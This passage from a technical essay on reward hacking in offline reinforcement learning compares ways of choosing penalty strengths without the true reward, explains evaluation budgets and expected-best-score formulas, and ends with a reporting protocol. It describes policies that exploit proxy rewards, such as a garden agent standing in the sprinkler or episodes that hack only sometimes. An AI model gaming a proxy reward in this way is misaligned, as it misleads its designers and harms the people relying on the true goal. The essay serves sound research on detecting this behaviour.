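BVFT chooses among value functions, which many algorithms learn along with a policy. In Q\*, the value function of the best possible policy, the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the average discounted value of the best action in the next state. Checking this on single recorded steps is misleading if the next state is random. Suppose an action earns nothing immediately and leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, with no discounting. Its correct value is 5, but each recorded step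 gives either 10 or 0, so the correct value function appears to have a squared error of 25.

Averaging over similar steps solves this problem, but it requires a way to decide which steps are similar. For each pair of candidates, BVFT groups recorded steps together if each candidate gives them nearly the same value. For each candidate in the pair, it then averages the right-hand side of the condition within each group and measures how far the candidate's values are from these averages. In the example, the average is 5 and the error disappears. A candidate's score is its largest error over all the pairings, and BVFT selects the candidate with the lowest score. Zhang and Jiang also remove the one remaining setting, how close two values must be to count as the same, by trying several levels and keeping the one with the smallest error.

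Zhang and Jiang report good results with BVFT on Atari games, sometimes with a twentieth of the data that Fitted Q Evaluation needed. BVFT's basic guarantee requires Q\* to be among the candidates and the records to cover every state and action. In tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a robot's joints, the learned value functions were often far from Q\*, and BVFT did worse. For those tasks, Zhang and Jiang use a variant of BVFT to choose among several estimates of each policy's value, including ones from Fitted Q Evaluation.

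Neither method helps if the recorded reward is the proxy. Fitted Q Evaluation then estimates the proxy return, and even a perfect estimate would lead the designer to choose the weakest penalty. BVFT looks for Q\* rather than high values, but this Q\* belongs to the best policy for the proxy. In the tomato garden, BVFT would therefore favour the value function of an agent that had learned to stand in the sprinkler. The hardness result of Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues is a separate obstacle, since it applies even when the recorded rewards are the true ones.

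Recorded runs become useful if experts add true rewards to them. For example, doctors could score a sample of past insulin decisions, and the designer could estimate a new policy's true return by giving more weight to decisions the policy would make more often than the doctors did. The n scored steps are then worth roughly n/(1 + χ²) steps from the new policy, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the recorded one. A thousand scores are worth about 500 if χ² is 1, but only 10 if χ² is 99. The scores also give no information about states that the doctors' patients never reached. The method can therefore compare cautious policies, which stay close to the doctors' decisions, but can't establish that a very different policy is safe.

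### Leaving the choice to the user

The designer can also leave the setting to the user. In *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022) train a policy with an input that controls the trade-off between staying close to the original behaviour and improving on it. The user can start with the original behaviour, gradually allow larger departures from it, and stop or return to an earlier setting if performance worsens or the behaviour becomes too unfamiliar.

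When applied to reward hacking, this method relies on the user's judgement for information about the true reward. It suits the tomato garden, whose owner can look at the plants, but is less suited to glucose control, where harm may build up slowly and each trial setting affects a patient. It fails if the user watches only the proxy. For example, a display of average traffic speed can look excellent while cars are stuck on the ramp.

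Small adjustments are safer only if behaviour changes gradually. In the traffic experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues, halving the coefficient from σ/10 to σ/20 turned one of the best policies into one of the worst. A user who had seen steady improvement up to that point would have had no warning of the drop.

| Rule | What the designer needs | What must hold | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
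| Highest worst-case return | Policies trained at several values of r, and an estimate of how their behaviour differs from the reference | The true reward correlates with the proxy on the reference policy's behaviour | The score misses harm in states that the reference never visits |
| Coefficient from theory | The proxy's standard deviation and a guess of r | Training follows the theoretical objective closely | A wrong scale makes the penalty far too weak |
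| Fixed distance from the reference | A reliable measure of distance and a tolerable loss | The reference policy is acceptable | An underestimated distance hides the hack |
| Transfer from other tasks | Similar tasks with a known true reward | The same setting works on the new task | The new task needs a very different setting |
| Offline policy selection | Recorded runs with true rewards | The records cover what the new policy does | Proxy rewards in the records favour the hack |
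| Choice at run time | A policy with an adjustable setting and an attentive user | Harm is visible early and reversible | The user notices too late or watches only the proxy |

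## Counting true-reward evaluations and reporting the whole sweep

All but the last of these rules assume that the designer cannot measure how well a new policy does, but many designers could do so a few times. A gardener can inspect the plants after a trial run, and a hospital can have doctors assess a short, supervised trial of an insulin policy. An experimenter can represent such cases by giving every method the same true-reward budget, which is the number of times a method or its tuning may consult the true reward, and counting every consultation. Selecting by proxy return needs a budget of zero, and oracle selection needs one large enough to test every setting.

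A count of true-reward evaluations depends on whether it includes tuning. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues plot each method's true return against the number of preferences it has used, which is already a budget curve because every preference carries information from the true reward. But one of the rival methods trains on the unrepaired proxy with a penalty and uses no preferences, so by this count it uses no true-reward information. In three of the four testbeds, they chose its penalty by comparing the true returns of 28 settings with three seeds each, or 84 trained policies. This uncounted access favours the rival, but the plot does not show it.

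### The expected best score after k evaluations

An experimenter who has already run a full search can work out what a designer with a smaller budget would have achieved. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, derived the formula for language-processing experiments. Let v₁ ≤ v₂ ≤ … ≤ vₙ be the true returns of n settings. A designer picks a setting at random k times, possibly repeating one, learns its true return each time and keeps the best. The best return is at most vᵢ if all k picks fall among the i lowest settings, which has probability (i/n)ᵏ. Subtracting the probability that all k picks fall among the i − 1 lowest leaves the probability that the best return is exactly vᵢ. The expected best return is therefore

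$$B_k = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \left[\left(\frac{i}{n}\right)^k - \left(\frac{i-1}{n}\right)^k\right]$$

For k = 1 this is the mean return over all the settings, and it approaches the highest return as k grows. The five penalties in the earlier example have true returns of 5, 30, 41, 48 and 55. For k = 2 their weights are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, which gives 45.2.

| Evaluations of the baseline | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
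|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best, repeats allowed | 35.8 | 45.2 | 49.0 | 50.9 | 52.0 |
| Expected best, no repeats | 35.8 | 47.6 | 51.5 | 53.6 | 55.0 |

A new method that scores 52 with one fixed setting leads until the baseline gets about five evaluations. If the designer never tests the same penalty twice, the baseline overtakes it at the fourth evaluation.

The lower row follows from a version of the formula by Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*. They showed that the original formula is too low on average when the n results are a random sample from a wider range of settings. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), who had proposed the original formula, replied with simulations in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*. They found that Tang and colleagues' version has no bias but varies more from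 one search to the next. With 30 results per search, the original had the smaller mean squared error. In a test with two text classifiers and 15 to 30 results each, the unbiased version also picked the worse classifier more often. They recommend the original, but Tang and colleagues' version, which samples without repeats, better describes a designer who works through a short, fixed list.

Both versions assume that the designer picks at random. But a designer tuning a penalty knows which end of the list is cautious and can start there. In the example, the strongest penalty gives 41, the next gives 48 and the third gives 55. The fourth gives 30, so the designer knows to go back. This designer overtakes the new method after three evaluations and runs only one policy that does worse than the reference. The random-pick curve is therefore too pessimistic when the designer knows which direction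 is safe.

The formula is also useful for interpreting the language-model sweep of Laidlaw and colleagues, where the best scores of the two penalties differ by only 0.13. The next table shows the results of applying it, with repeats allowed, to the published medians at the nine coefficients. The reference policy scores 16.37.

| Coefficients evaluated | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Best of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
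| Chi-squared | 15.46 | 16.47 | 16.69 | 16.78 | 16.82 | 16.94 |
| KL | 13.33 | 15.12 | 15.89 | 16.25 | 16.44 | 16.81 |

A designer who uses chi-squared can expect to beat the reference policy after two evaluations, while one who uses KL needs five, or four if no setting is repeated. Oracle selection hides nearly all of this difference. A range with fewer weak penalties would have raised KL's curve.

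### Budgets and the ranking of offline algorithms

Dodge and colleagues (2019) found that which of two methods performs better can depend on how many hyperparameter settings are tried. They tried 50 random settings each for a simple classifier (logistic regression) and a convolutional neural network on a task of rating the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with up to about ten settings, and the network had the higher expected accuracy with more. The network's best accuracy was 40.5%, compared with 39.8% for logistic regression.

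Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, applied the formula to offline reinforcement learning. Their budget is the number of trained policies that a designer may run in the real environment. They used published results for a simulated hopping robot to calculate the expected best return for several algorithms, five of which appear below. Behavioural cloning copies the recorded actions, and CQL is Conservative Q-learning.

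| Algorithm | Settings tried | 1 policy | 2 policies | 4 policies | 8 policies | 15 policies | All settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3 | 1,794 | 2,057 | – | – | – | 2,179 |
| CQL | 30 | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,603 | 2,832 |
| PLAS | 15 | 1,475 | 1,833 | 2,096 | 2,316 | 2,507 | 2,507 |
| CRR | 12 | 1,013 | 1,339 | 1,545 | 1,636 | – | 1,668 |
| BREMEN | 12 | 883 | 1,148 | 1,439 | 1,691 | – | 1,795 |

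For a designer who can test no more than four policies, behavioural cloning is slightly better than CQL, even though it had only three settings to choose from. A paper that reported only the last column would show CQL far ahead. BREMEN overtakes CRR between four and eight policies. Unequal searches also distort the last column, where CQL leads PLAS by 325 points. When both have 15 evaluations, CQL leads by only 96, so about 70% of its lead comes from the larger search.

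Kurenkov and Kolesnikov then ran their own experiments on energy management, stock trading and an industrial control task, with an equal search for each of three algorithms. Behavioural cloning was again competitive at small budgets. They also compared rules for deciding which policies to test, including Fitted Q Evaluation. Picking at random was often competitive with these rules at small budgets and was sometimes best. Anyone who proposes a rule for choosing settings without the true reward should therefore compare it with picking at random.

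The expected best score counts only the best policy found and ignores what happened during the other trials, which matters more when policies may hack. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov accept that this limits its use where trials are risky. In the traffic sweep of Laidlaw and colleagues, five of the seven coefficients for the chi-squared action penalty gave policies worse than the reference, compared with three of seven for the penalty on states and actions. A designer who tested three coefficients at random would run an average of 2.1 policies worse than the reference with the action penalty and 1.3 with the other. The chance that all three would be worse is 36% and 8%, respectively. A budget curve for a reward-hacking benchmark should come with figures like these.

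### Tuning on single episodes

In these calculations, evaluating a policy reveals its exact return, or at least a good average. In real use, a designer may see one noisy run at a time, so Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, count the budget in episodes. They also define a method as an algorithm plus a range for each hyperparameter, with the same ranges used on every data set. Otherwise, researchers could use knowledge of each task to choose its ranges, and the budget would not include that knowledge.

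The chi-squared sweeps of Laidlaw and colleagues meet this definition because their range is the same in all four simulators when measured in σ, the proxy's standard deviation. Their KL sweeps don't meet it, because the strongest coefficient is 12σ in glucose, 15σ in the pandemic testbed, 50σ in traffic and 320σ in the tomato garden.

Jackson and colleagues first sample settings from the fixed range, train 20 policies and record each policy's return over many episodes. They then simulate tuning on these records:

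1. Draw eight of the 20 policies at random.
2. Choose one of the eight with a bandit algorithm, which favours policies that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried.
3. Draw one recorded episode for that policy and update the estimate of its return.
4. After each episode, note which policy has the highest estimate and record its true average return.
5. Repeat the whole simulation 500 times and average the results.

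The fourth step separates choosing a policy from grading it. The simulated designer chooses by noisy returns, but the score is the chosen policy's average over many episodes, so a lucky episode cannot inflate it. The curve would still differ somewhat with a different sample of 20 recorded policies.

None of the ten algorithms tested did well on all nine data sets. ReBRAC was best at one or more budgets on five data sets, and IQL on four. Three algorithms that learn a simulator of the environment never ranked above sixth or beat behavioural cloning at any budget on tasks outside simulated walking and running. One of them, MOReL, had come closest to RAMBO on the robot tasks described earlier. Researchers had originally evaluated all three only on tasks of that kind.

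More evaluations sometimes made the choice worse. For ReBRAC on one data set, Jackson and colleagues found a group of "distractor policies", which had mediocre average returns but higher best episodes than the policies that were better on average. For example, suppose one policy always earns 80, and four erratic policies each earn 100 in 40% of episodes and 40 in the rest, an average of 64. If the designer runs one episode each of the steady policy and one erratic policy, the erratic one scores higher 40% of the time. If the designer runs one episode of all five, an erratic policy scores highest 87% of the time. Only repeated episodes of the same policies correct the mistake. A policy that hacks in some episodes and behaves well in others could mislead a designer in the same way.

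### What to publish, and what it costs

The score at every coefficient is the most useful thing to publish, because a budget curve needs the results of every setting. Laidlaw and colleagues did this, and it took only a few extra pages because the runs already existed. Publishing each seed separately would be better still, since a median and a standard deviation do not show how many runs failed. A full table does not show choices made outside the sweep, such as the network size or the design of the testbed.

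*A trade-off curve* prevents a different mistake, comparing two methods at a single point each when the points differ in something besides quality. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) faced this problem with answer length in *ODIN*. Language-model judges tend to favour long answers, so a higher score may reflect only extra words. They trained policies at many combinations of settings, had GPT-4 compare the answers with those of the starting policy, and plotted every policy's score against its average answer length. They then compared the methods by their best score at each length.

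The ODIN reward model did better than the ordinary one at every average length of 210 tokens (word pieces) or more. The baselines were searched more widely and given more computing time, because their results also included runs with a length penalty and with a limit on extreme rewards. Chen and colleagues took three checkpoints from each run: step 500, the last step (702), and the one with the highest reward on evaluation prompts. A designer could apply all three rules without the judge. Eight students also compared answers from policies of similar length, and they preferred ODIN's at all three lengths tested.

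The method needs a training run and a set of judgements for every point. Its upper edge is also a form of oracle selection, because it takes the highest-scoring point at each length. With 300 prompts, the standard error of one score can be as large as 5.8 points, so the highest of many scores is partly luck. For a penalty, the natural horizontal axis is the distance from the reference policy, which a designer can measure.

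*Reporting oracle and non-oracle scores side by side* shows how much each method gains from tuning on the true reward. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, Rigter and colleagues, and Fu and colleagues all published such pairs, and the labelling rule from domain generalisation at least lets readers see which score is which. In the table for the hopping robot, the non-oracle score can be the expected score of a single random pick. The gap between evaluating one policy and evaluating all settings is then 1,059 points for CQL and 385 for behavioural cloning. This practice takes little computing, but someone has to choose the non-oracle rule, and a poor rule makes a method that is sensitive to its settings look worse than it would with carefully chosen settings.

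Selection noise calls for re-evaluating the chosen setting on fresh seeds. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) explains that no correction is perfect, because in most cases of interest no estimator of the best setting's value is unbiased in general. Researchers can still choose the direction of the error, and an estimate that is not too high on average gives more confidence that a properly tuned method can reach it. Fresh seeds provide such an estimate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used new seeds to check the rewards their method had repaired, and could reliably train good policies on them. But in the glucose testbed, training for longer than they had during the repair eventually lowered the true return, and fresh seeds at the original length would not have revealed this. Fresh seeds also require more training. A glucose run with a well-trained discriminator took 37 hours, so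 five new seeds would add 185 hours.

*Equal searches for all methods* stop a method from winning because it had more chances, as CQL partly did against PLAS. They also multiply the computation needed by the number of methods. A search with equal counts can still be unfair, because methods have different ranges to search and years of experience have already narrowed the ranges of popular ones, as Dodge and colleagues (2019) point out. The range also needs checking afterwards, which readers can do only if it is published. In the traffic testbed, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reported searching KL coefficients from 0.00005 to 0.005 for their penalised rival, and the best was 0.005, the strongest they tried. A stronger penalty might have done better, so the rival's score there may be below its maximum.

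*A statement of every use of the true reward* gives readers information that a table of scores cannot. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come close to providing one, but a reader has to collect the uses from several parts of the paper. The statement takes about a paragraph if the researchers kept a record from the start. Few researchers report such details unless a rule requires it. When Dodge and colleagues (2019) checked 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of settings tried and 8% the range searched.

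### A protocol for authors and reviewers

1. State how a designer could measure the true reward in the intended use, and how many measurements they could afford. The answer may be none.
2. Before the main runs, fix the range of settings for each method, including the length of training and the rule for choosing checkpoints. Keep the range the same on every task, in units such as σ that a designer can compute.
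3. Name the selection rule for each method and check that it stays within the budget.
4. Run the same number of settings for every method. If the best one lies at the end of its range, extend the range and say so.
5. Rerun the setting that the rule picks, and the one that the oracle picks, on new seeds. Report both scores next to the reference policy's.
6. Publish the true and proxy returns of every setting and seed, with the expected best score for each budget and the share of settings that do worse than the reference.
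7. List every use of the true reward, which method benefited and how many evaluations it took. Include the reference policy, the design of the testbed and any settings copied from earlier papers.

Reviewers can ask for the seventh item even if the authors cannot run more experiments. If the paper includes the full sweep, reviewers can also apply a different selection rule and calculate the budget curve themselves, and they should do both before accepting a narrow win.
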